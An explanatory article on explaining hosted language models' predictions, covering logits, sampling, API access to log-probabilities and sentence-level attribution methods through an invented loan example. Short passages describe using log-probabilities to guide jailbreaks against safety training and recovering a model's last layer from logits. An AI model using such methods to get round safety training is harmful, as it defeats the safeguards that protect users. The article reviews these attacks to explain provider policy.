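# Explaining the predictions of black-box language models: what text-only access hides and what logits and token embeddings add

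## From input text to prediction: the quantities involved

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. By doing this repeatedly, it produces essays, code and answers to questions. Organisations also use it for narrower tasks, such as assigning a triage label to a patient's message at a clinic or making a recommendation from a credit file at a bank. The label, score or decision that an application derives from the model's output is called a downstream prediction. The model often runs on a provider's servers, and the application can reach this hosted model only through the provider's application programming interface (API). People outside the provider see only the text sent to the model and the text it returns, so to them the model is a black box.

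People affected by a language model's prediction, or responsible for it, want to know why the model made it. Researchers have many methods for explaining predictions. Some need only the model's output text, while others need probabilities or the vectors and weights inside the network. Following a single prediction from the input text to the output shows what these quantities are.

Take an invented loan application. A hosted model receives a note of four sentences:

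- A: The applicant missed a payment last spring.
- B: The loan is for a delivery van.
- C: She has held the same job for nine years.
- D: Warm greetings to everyone at the branch.

The instruction is to answer in one word, "refer" (pass the case to a loan officer) or "approve". The model gives "refer" a probability of 0.90 and "approve" the remaining 0.10. The application records "refer".

### From the note to a final vector

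Before the network runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens correspond loosely to words. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on explanation methods, splits "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, two of them for "Krusty". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. A method that scores single tokens can therefore give a loan officer scores for fragments of words. Whole sentences are a more useful unit for the loan note.

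Each token picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token embedding, the vector that stands for the token as it enters the network. Some real sizes help here. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and each of its token embeddings is a list of 2,880 numbers. (A text embedding, which some providers sell through a separate API, is something else: one vector for a whole passage.)

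The embedding of "payment" starts out the same in every note. Context comes in through the layers, of which gpt-oss-120b has 36. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which transforms each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its own output, so that the vector at each position is a running total, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the residual stream. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write it as

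$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token embedding, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks in layer $l$. The vectors that arise along the way are the model's activations.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position in the prompt can collect information from all of the text. After the final layer, the model rescales the vector at that position to produce the final vector, $z$. The note affects the choice of the next token only through $z$.

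### From the final vector to a word

The model now compares $z$ with one vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. These vectors are the columns of the unembedding matrix, and the comparison is a dot product:

$$\text{logit}_t = z \cdot u_t$$

A logit is the raw score of one possible next token. gpt-oss-120b computes 201,088 logits at every step. Its embedding and unembedding matrices together hold 1.16 billion parameters (2 × 201,088 × 2,880).

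Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(\text{logit}_t)}{\sum_s \exp(\text{logit}_s)}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Softmax turns logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. It keeps the ranking but discards the overall level, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities, for the few most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary, so, as Chlenski and colleagues point out, a few log-probabilities are not enough to recover the logits. Subtracting one log-probability from another does cancel the constant,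 which gives the difference between the two logits. For "refer" in the loan example, the log-probability is ln 0.90, or about −0.11.

The last step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. The model divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax. In the toy vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 brings the four words' probabilities to between 0.23 and 0.27.

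The same arithmetic applies to the loan. At temperature 1, the odds of "refer" against "approve" are 9 to 1. At 0.5 they are 81 to 1, and "refer" comes up in about 99% of runs. At 2 they are 3 to 1, and "refer" comes up in 75% of runs. The final vector is identical in all three cases. Anyone who counts answers over repeated calls is measuring the combined effect of the model and the temperature, and needs to know the temperature to separate the two.

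A temperature of zero normally means greedy decoding, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as deterministic, meaning that the same model given the same context produces the same string. On a real server, the output can still vary because providers process many requests in one batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and fast software chooses that order according to the shape of the batch. If the top two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can swap them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one fixed prompt to the model Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output departed from the solo run at token 58, while three other batch arrangements reproduced the solo run exactly. A test of one prompt shows that this can happen,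 but not how often. Rounding is unlikely to change a loan's label when the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, but it could when they are 0.501 and 0.499, even if the note stays the same.

The chosen token then joins the input and the model runs again. For a one-word answer, this loop ends almost immediately. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. The gpt-oss models write their working in one channel and the answer for the user in another. In a reasoning model, the word "refer" depends on both the note and the working that precedes it. A probability of 0.90 at the last step is therefore conditional on that working, and a second run with different working could produce a different probability.

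### What an outsider can see

With text-only access, a user sees only the text sent and the text returned. The provider does not expose the embeddings, activations, final vector, logits or probabilities. A single greedy call to the loan model returns the same "refer" whether the probability of that word is 0.90 or 0.51. An answer that must be one of two words carries at most one bit of information, whereas the final vector used to compute it may have thousands of coordinates.

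Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, most often log-probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes log-probabilities, full logits, input embeddings and some activations in this category. So a paying customer who gets log-probabilities for five tokens and a contracted evaluator who gets every logit both have grey-box access, though the evaluator can do much more with it. White-box access provides the weights, all the activations and the gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as a number inside the network changes.

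Other writers use "grey-box" differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the deployment (prompts, logs, document stores, tool records) but not the model's internals. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses it for knowledge of the client organisation and its industry, and acknowledges that the model itself may remain a black box. The bank's engineers could have grey-box access in both senses and still have text-only access to the model.

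### Three meanings of "why"

If the applicant asks why the answer was "refer", she may want to know which parts of her note made the difference. An attribution assigns a number to each part of the input to show how much it contributed. The most direct way to get these numbers is ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring how much the output changes. With white-box access, one can compute gradients instead.

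Attributing a prediction to its input takes more care with a language model than with an ordinary classifier, because the model's own output becomes part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", the French words the model had just produced, whereas if only the English prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. In a test on 120 factual questions where every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of it and the question received 25%. This does not mean that the question hardly mattered. When a loan decision follows a page of the model's working, for example, the working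 may get most of the credit because it already contains what the model took from the note.

She may instead be asking how sure the model was. The relevant quantity is then the 0.90, which contains no information about sentences A to D. This number can be defined as the raw probability of "refer" or as that word's share of the probability on the two permitted answers. If the model had put 0.45 on "refer", 0.05 on "approve" and the other half on openings such as "The" or "Based", the raw probability would be 0.45, but the share would still be 0.90. In the loan example the two permitted words take up all the probability, so the definitions agree. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two definitions on five small open models. They measured calibration error, roughly the gap between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Across 125 combinations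 of model, dataset and prompt, switching definitions changed the error by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066. The 0.90 in the loan example deserves trust if about nine in ten of the notes that get this score really should go to a loan officer.

A researcher who asks "why", however, probably wants to know what computation inside the network produced the answer, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. Because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are a linear function of $z$, someone with white-box access can split the logit for "refer" into contributions from individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and feedforward blocks, as Ferrando and colleagues show. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) observed that such methods generally need the weights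 and do not work through a text API. Ablation by deleting a sentence and measuring the change in probability can show that the sentence had an effect, but not what the network did with it. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own attributions.

The three questions can have unrelated answers. A model could assign "refer" a probability of 0.99 even though removing any single sentence would barely change it, because either of two sentences is enough on its own. Two models could give the same probability and depend on the same sentence but compute the result differently.

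Some researchers would add a question about training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses which parts of the input mattered, which ideas inside the model were responsible, and which training examples resemble the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise covers attribution to training data alongside attribution to inputs and internal components. Answering the question about training data requires the training set, which even white-box access to weights, activations and gradients does not provide. Singh and colleagues note that the training set is often unknown or out of reach.

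### The model and the application around it

The applicant deals with the bank, and explaining the model does not by itself explain the bank's application that uses it. OpenAI made a related distinction when it published gpt-oss. It called the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the models into a wide range of systems and make their own decisions about those systems.

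The application puts a system prompt before the note, perhaps with the bank's lending policy, and may also give the loan model retrieved documents, such as the applicant's account history. If the history also records the missed payment, deleting sentence A from the note leaves that fact in the model's input. An ablation of the note would correctly show that sentence A has little effect on the prediction, but this result would be badly misleading about the effect of the missed payment.

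The bank's decision can also depend on rules applied after the model has answered. Suppose the bank has access to log-probabilities and sends a case to a loan officer whenever the probability of "refer" is above 0.20. If a change to the note cut that probability from 0.90 to 0.30, "approve" would become the model's more likely answer, but the bank would still refer the case. Or suppose a rule refers every loan above a certain amount. For those loans, the model's answer has no effect on the decision, so even a complete explanation of the answer would not explain the decision.

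Even the step that extracts a label from the text can determine the result. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models on four-option science questions, using a scoring program that read only the first character of each answer. Average accuracy was 0.80 with ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, accuracy fell to 0.14, below random guessing, because the outputs opened with words like "Let" or "First". A program that searched the same outputs for the final answer brought accuracy back to 0.76. Most of the drop therefore came from the scoring program, and examining the models' activations would not have revealed the cause.

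## What hosted models reveal and why providers withhold the rest

When the bank builds its loan application on a hosted model, the provider decides which of the quantities behind "refer" the bank's engineers can see. With the most capable models, they may see only the text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. The engineers therefore cannot read off the 0.90 or request greedy decoding. If they count answers over repeated calls, they are sampling at a temperature they did not choose.

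### What comes back from the API

Support varies by model, so a provider's general documentation is a poor guide. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, still listed an option for log-probabilities, although GPT-6 Astra does not support it. The changelog entry covers only GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's entry for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, dated 22 September, mentions neither setting, and a customer of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra would have to send a test request to find out whether it supports them.

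The table compares four providers. The rows for Anthropic, Google and Fireworks AI (which hosts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download) are based on those companies' documentation from 2025. Newer models may behave differently.

| Provider and model | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Reasoning | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None | Not adjustable | Encrypted; the API has a summary option | Separate API |
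| Anthropic, Claude 4 (2025) | None | Adjustable, except during extended reasoning | Summary | None of its own |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 on Vertex AI (2025) | Up to 20 tokens | Adjustable | Summary | Separate API |
| Fireworks AI, open-weight models (2025) | Up to 5 tokens | Adjustable | Raw, if the model produces any | Separate API |

An application can store the model's encrypted reasoning and send it back on the next turn, but cannot read it. OpenAI's *Shared*, a reference page for common settings, also includes an option for a summary of this reasoning. Even raw reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The text embeddings come from separate models, so they reveal nothing about the token embeddings inside GPT-6 Astra.

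Whether users can get log-probabilities can also depend on the interface they use to reach a model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Podivin describes requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's interface for OpenAI-style requests. The server rejected the field as unknown, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not support it yet.

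With open-weight models, the host chooses the limit of five tokens. A bank that ran gpt-oss-120b on its own hardware could read all 201,088 logits and the activations.

### The retreat from log-probabilities

OpenAI used to reveal more. Its API for GPT-3 returned log-probabilities for up to five candidate tokens at each position. The chat API launched without them in March 2023, but OpenAI added them that December and later raised the limit to 20. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer says they used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove them when switching from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. According to a reply, the loss began with o1-preview, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

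The option then partly returned. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested the later models GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while the other three produced a server error when developers requested two or more. Another participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4-mini.

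The log-probability of the chosen token is useful even on its own. If "refer" has a probability of 0.90, "approve" can have at most 0.10, so the odds of "refer" over "approve" are at least 9 to 1. Calculating the exact log-odds also requires the probability of "approve".

Two of the failing requests in that thread set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without working through the problem first. According to the changelog, GPT-6 Astra has no such level, so its customers cannot turn reasoning off to get a simpler model with more visible probabilities.

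Temperature has a similar history. One participant in the thread, inferring from the API's behaviour, reported that OpenAI had earlier forced a related setting, top_p, to 0.98 and might now be ignoring customers' values without telling them. With top_p at 0.98, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.98. If "refer" had a probability of 0.99, that set would contain "refer" alone, and "approve" would never appear however many times the bank repeated the call. Hidden sampling settings can therefore distort probabilities estimated by counting outputs.

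Log-probabilities are also harder to interpret in a reasoning model. Write $x$ for the loan note, $r$ for the model's working and $y$ for the answer. The probability that a fresh run ends in $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The API could at best return the last factor, for the one $r$ that the model wrote. Suppose that 70% of runs produce working that favours referral and the other 30% produce working that favours approval. The probability of "refer" is 0.99 after the first kind of working and 0.01 after the second. The answer will look nearly certain in every run, yet the overall probability of "refer" is 0.70. Estimating that overall probability takes many runs, even if the provider returns every log-probability. This may be part of why OpenAI dropped log-probabilities for reasoning models, though the changelog gives no reason.

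### A probability from the Decisions API

One OpenAI product, the Decisions API, does return a probability. OpenAI released it in beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents it as a faster way to ask GPT-6 Luna questions with bounded answers. A developer writes a question, defines the allowed answers and supplies text, images or structured data.

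*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news summary of the release, lists the types of answer the API returns. A "predicate" estimates the probability that a condition is true, a "choice" is one of the developer's predefined options, and a "score" rates the input against the ordered levels of a rubric.

The bank could use a predicate such as "This application needs review by a loan officer". Its engineers could then delete sentence A, ask again and see how much the probability changes. At the listed price of $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, a thousand altered versions of a 500-token file would cost about five cents.

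This would explain the Decisions API's own predictions. If the bank's application gets its labels from GPT-6 Astra, the Decisions API's probabilities come from a different model, and sentence A may affect one model's predictions more than the other's.

The probability may also be too coarse for some purposes. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the API returned a probability of 0.0. A softmax over finite logits never produces exactly zero, so if the number started as a softmax probability, it was rounded. The log-odds of an exact zero are minus infinity, and an ablation that slightly raises a very small probability could appear to have no effect.

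OpenAI describes what a predicate's number estimates but not how it computes the number. The number could be the probability of an answer token, the output of a component trained for the purpose, or a value adjusted afterwards to match observed frequencies. OpenAI's *Decisions*, the guide to the API, recommends setting thresholds using labelled examples from one's own application. This is sensible however OpenAI computes the number, and it makes the customer responsible for checking it.

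Google goes further in its marketing. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) announced a competing product on 11 November and described its decisions as calibrated, meaning that its probabilities should match how often it is right. TypeSafe, a smaller company, made the same promise for Jev, the model that started this line of products. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with human judgements of whether a document was relevant to a search query. In one test collection, people had judged only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant. The error was mostly one of scale, and a two-parameter correction fitted on 2,257 pairs from an earlier collection removed much of it in the new one. This suggests that a modest set of labelled cases can correct much of a model's miscalibration, though it doesn't show how well calibrated OpenAI's or Google's models are.

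A badly scaled probability can still rank cases correctly, which is enough for many applications. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, used Google's model to score 20 short support tickets that he had labelled by hand as billing or other. Two of the billing tickets scored 0.415 and 0.406, so a cutoff of 0.50 would have sent them to the wrong queue. A cutoff of 0.35 would have included both and still excluded a ticket about moving an account to another company, which scored 0.28. Levin considers 20 tickets far too few to choose a real threshold and recommends labelling at least 100 to 150 examples of each answer.

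*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, with Hamel Husain, 2026) describes a larger test, which ran six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent to find the logs that contained a failure. OpenAI's model separated failures from successes best. It was one of three models that reached at least 80% precision (the share of flagged logs that contained a failure) and 80% recall (the share of failures that were flagged) at a single threshold.

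### What logits reveal about the model

Providers have a security reason to be careful with logits, and it follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. If the final vector $z$ has $d$ coordinates and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the dot products that give the logits can be written together as

$$\ell = W z$$

where $W$ is a table of $V$ rows and $d$ columns (the unembedding matrix turned on its side). $V$ is usually much larger than $d$. The model produces $V$ numbers, but it has only $d$ degrees of freedom to produce them with.

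For example, suppose a toy model's final vector has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and its vocabulary has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are then $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, so the third is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who saw enough outputs would notice that they all lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, and would conclude that the hidden layer has a width of two. They would also learn how the three tokens' vectors relate to one another, which is information about the last layer's weights.

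The same holds for the full-size model gpt-oss-120b, whose 201,088 logits always lie in a space of at most 2,880 dimensions. Log-probabilities still reveal this structure, because subtracting the same constant from every logit adds at most one dimension. An observer can recover the last layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, because for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, the pair $WG$ and $G^{-1}z$ gives exactly the same logits as $W$ and $z$, and the observer cannot distinguish the two pairs from outputs alone.

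Two groups demonstrated this on commercial models in 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of OpenAI's small Ada and Babbage models for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

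The API at the time returned only a few log-probabilities per call, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers could use the two features together to recover the log-probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem.

Nobody could run a copy of a model from its last layer alone, which in gpt-oss-120b holds about 579 million parameters, roughly half a percent of the model. The width does help a competitor estimate a model's size, which companies now tend to keep secret. But the leak had a fairly narrow fix, which was to stop customers from combining log-probabilities with adjusted scores. The leak therefore does not seem sufficient to explain why a provider would remove log-probabilities altogether.

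### Copying, misuse and the reasons that companies give

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, is probably the larger commercial worry. Probabilities make it more efficient because a returned value of 0.90 shows how close the note was to the decision threshold, while the label "refer" shows only which side it fell on. Estimating that 0.90 from sampled labels with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 900 calls, since $0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.01^2 = 900$. The bank's engineers need just as many calls when they want to explain a prediction, and an API provider has no obvious way to distinguish them from imitators.

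Withholding probabilities makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained six smaller models on about 800,000 text samples, prepared largely with its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. The training used no logits from R1, only text that included the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably protects a provider against distillation more than hiding the log-probabilities does.

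Probabilities also help attackers bypass a model's safety training. An attacker who sees only refusals can't tell whether changing the prompt helped. With log-probabilities, the attacker can see that a change made compliance slightly more likely and build on it. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used this signal against several models. They used other methods to jailbreak the Claude models of the time, which didn't return log-probabilities.

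Companies have said more about why they hide reasoning than about why they hide probabilities. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it said it would hide the raw reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 lists preventing misuse as a reason for summarising the reasoning. The changelog for GPT-6 Astra doesn't explain why log-probabilities are missing. Possible reasons include leakage, distillation, jailbreaks and the unclear meaning of a reasoning model's probabilities, but these are guesses. Another guess is that few customers used the feature and OpenAI did not want to maintain it.

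### The case for giving researchers more

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, approached the question from the other side. They reviewed published safety research to see what kinds of access it had relied on, and interviewed researchers about what they needed. Insufficient access often limited the work, but the access required differed greatly between research areas. They therefore proposed research APIs that would give each project the minimum it needs. (Special arrangements for auditors follow similar reasoning.)

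That principle fits the loan example well. To measure how much sentence A matters, the engineers need the log-probabilities of two words, "refer" and "approve", for a few versions of one note. Recovering the model's last layer takes scores for a large part of the vocabulary, over thousands of prompts. A provider could give the engineers what they need without making that recovery practical, for instance by returning probabilities only for answers that the customer names in advance. The Decisions API already comes close to this. Distillation is harder to prevent, because even a single probability per call helps someone copy the bank's classifier, though the copy would not reproduce GPT-6 Astra itself.

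Finlayson and colleagues argued in favor of exposure because the space in which a model's logits lie identifies that model. Customers could use this information to check which model a provider is serving and whether it has changed. On this view, a provider that hides the information also removes one of the few ways for outsiders to hold it to account.

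## Attribution from output probabilities

To measure how each sentence of the loan note affects the choice between "refer" and "approve", the bank's engineers need the log-probabilities of both words for each version of the note. GPT-6 Astra does not return them, so suppose the bank uses a model that does.

### Why two log-probabilities are enough

In logarithms, the division in the softmax becomes a subtraction:

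$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

The constant $C$ depends on every logit but is the same for every token, so it cancels in a difference:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{refer}) - \log P(\text{approve}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{refer}} - u_{\text{approve}})$$

The quantity $\ell$ is the log-odds. For the loan note it is ln 0.90 − ln 0.10, or 2.20.

Chlenski and colleagues build their method on the log-odds because, unlike a single log-probability, they are a linear function of the final vector $z$. If $v$ is the difference between the two unembedding vectors and deleting a sentence changes the final vector from $z$ to $z'$, the log-odds fall by $(z - z') \cdot v$. An outsider with two log-probabilities can therefore measure how far the final vector moved along $v$, the only direction that matters for this choice.

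Much of the movement is at right angles to $v$ and does not affect the log-odds. In the open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined, the cosine of the angle between the movement and $v$ was usually close to zero and reached at most about 0.4. A sentence with zero attribution may therefore still have changed the model's internal state considerably.

Raw logits add little here. The difference between the logits of "refer" and "approve" is the same 2.20. The logits would also show whether a sentence raised one or lowered the other, but this distinction doesn't affect the answer, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

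With three or more labels, choosing which quantity to explain takes more care. Suppose the model could also answer "decline", and one sentence raises only the logit of "decline". The log-probability of "refer" then falls, because the probabilities must sum to one. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that explains logits by default for this reason. Log-odds for each pair of labels solve the same problem without logits. In this example, the log-odds of "refer" against "approve" stay the same, while those of "refer" against "decline" fall.

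### Missing labels and variant spellings

The subtraction fails if the API leaves out one of the labels. Chlenski and colleagues used six hosted models that returned the 19 most likely tokens. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the label scores were missing, depending on the model. On ANLI, where the model must choose among three logical relations between two texts, between 13.5% and 51.0% were missing.

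Filling in an arbitrary low number for a missing label works badly. When Chlenski and colleagues tried it on BoolQ, 15% of the sentence deletions for GPT-4.1 received an attribution of plus or minus 59, although 99% of the observed attributions were smaller than 42. The made-up values accounted for 81% of the variance. Dropping the incomplete cases is better, but it loses the cases where the model is most confident, because a label goes missing when the model is nearly certain of the other one.

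When a token is missing from the list, we can keep the case without inventing a value, because the token's log-probability can be no higher than that of the least likely token listed. Suppose "refer" has a log-probability near zero, "approve" is missing, and the least likely token listed has a log-probability of −12. The log-odds of "refer" over "approve" are then at least about 12. If deleting sentence A returns "approve" to the list and the log-odds are now 3, A's attribution is at least about 9.

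Spelling variants cause an error that is harder to notice. A vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "refer", "Refer" and "refer" with a space in front, and the model can spread its probability over all of them. Suppose "refer" has 0.50 and "Refer" has 0.40, and deleting the greeting changes these to 0.30 and 0.60. The total is still 0.90, but an engineer who read only the lower-case token would give the greeting an attribution of ln 0.50 − ln 0.30, or about 0.51. Chlenski and colleagues avoid this by adding the probabilities of nine variants of each label before taking the logarithm. The result is no longer exactly linear in $z$, but they found that it closely tracks the single-token version.

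### Leave-one-out on the loan note

The simplest attribution method deletes one part at a time. The leave-one-out attribution of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x$ is the full input and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that part. For $N$ parts this takes $N + 1$ calls, so the loan note takes five. Suppose they give these results:

| Sentence removed | P(refer) | Log-odds | Attribution in log-odds | Change in probability | Attribution from the label alone |
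|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | | | |
| A: missed payment | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B: delivery van | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C: nine years in the same job | 0.96 | 3.18 | −0.98 | −0.06 | 0 |
| D: greetings | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The missed payment multiplies the odds of "refer" by six, from 1.5 to 9. The steady job in sentence C helps the applicant by lowering the odds from 24 to 9.

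The last column is what the engineers would get from greedy text. "Refer" stays above 0.50 in all five versions, so the model gives the same answer every time and every attribution is zero. As *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, a method that sees only the chosen token can detect only changes in which token comes first. (Repeated sampling, or a scalarizer applied to longer answers, can recover some of the lost detail at the price of more calls.)

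Sentence C looks a fifth as important as A when measured in probability, but more than half as important in log-odds. The probability of "refer" was already close to 1, so removing C could raise it only slightly. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing how strongly two sentences influence the model, but a bank that acts on a probability threshold also needs the probability figures in the second column.

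Small differences between attributions are not very reliable on a hosted model. Chlenski and colleagues ran the same BoolQ deletions repeatedly on GPT-4o. The attributions from two runs had a correlation of 0.95, but their rank orders had a correlation of only 0.87 because the order of the many near-zero attributions changed between runs. The bank can rely on A and C having opposite effects, but B's lead over D might disappear in a second run.

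Deletion also cannot measure the effect of information missing from the text, however precise the measurements are. Chlenski and colleagues note that a "false" answer in BoolQ often rests on something the passage does not mention, so no sentence can receive credit for it. If the loan model leaned towards "refer" because the note never states the applicant's income, the table would not show it.

### LIME and Shapley values

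Leave-one-out looks at the note with everything in it and with one thing missing. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016, also deletes several parts at once. It records each version of the note as a list $m$ of ones and zeros, one for each sentence kept or deleted, and gets the log-odds for each version. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\min_{b,\,w} \sum_k \pi(m_k)\left(b + w \cdot m_k - \ell(m_k)\right)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

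The fitted weights $w$ are the attributions. The function $\pi$ gives more influence to versions that resemble the original, and the penalty $R$ can push small weights to zero. If there is no penalty and $\pi$ is so narrow that only the full note and the single deletions affect the fit, the weights are exactly the leave-one-out numbers.

LIME's standard settings use thousands of versions of a text, however short it is. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to a fixed number of versions per part of the text and deletes only a few parts at a time. At ten versions per part, a note of 20 sentences would need about 200 calls.

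Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with an empty note and putting the sentences back in a random order. The Shapley value of a sentence is the average change in the log-odds at the moment when that sentence goes in, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[\ell(S \cup \{i\}) - \ell(S)\right]$$

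Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ sentences and $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out sentence $i$. The values always add up to the difference between the full note and the empty one, whereas leave-one-out values may not. An exact calculation needs one call for every subset, which means 16 calls for four sentences and 1,048,576 for twenty, or about 12 days at one call per second.

In practice, people estimate Shapley values from a sample. KernelSHAP, the usual method, is the LIME regression with one particular choice of $\pi$:

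$$\pi(m) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|m|}\,|m|\,(n-|m|)}$$

where $|m|$ is the number of sentences kept. For the loan note, versions with one or three sentences get a weight of 0.25 and versions with two get 0.125. The fit has to match the full and the empty note exactly. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models of the kind that Jev started, capped the sample at 512 subsets per input. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum at a couple of hundred calls.

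Monteiro Paes and colleagues save calls in another way, by varying only the sentences near the one they are scoring. They also score larger units of text before smaller ones. In a text of 20 sentences with 15 words each, scoring every word by leave-one-out takes 301 calls, while scoring the sentences first and then only the words in the two highest-scoring sentences takes 51.

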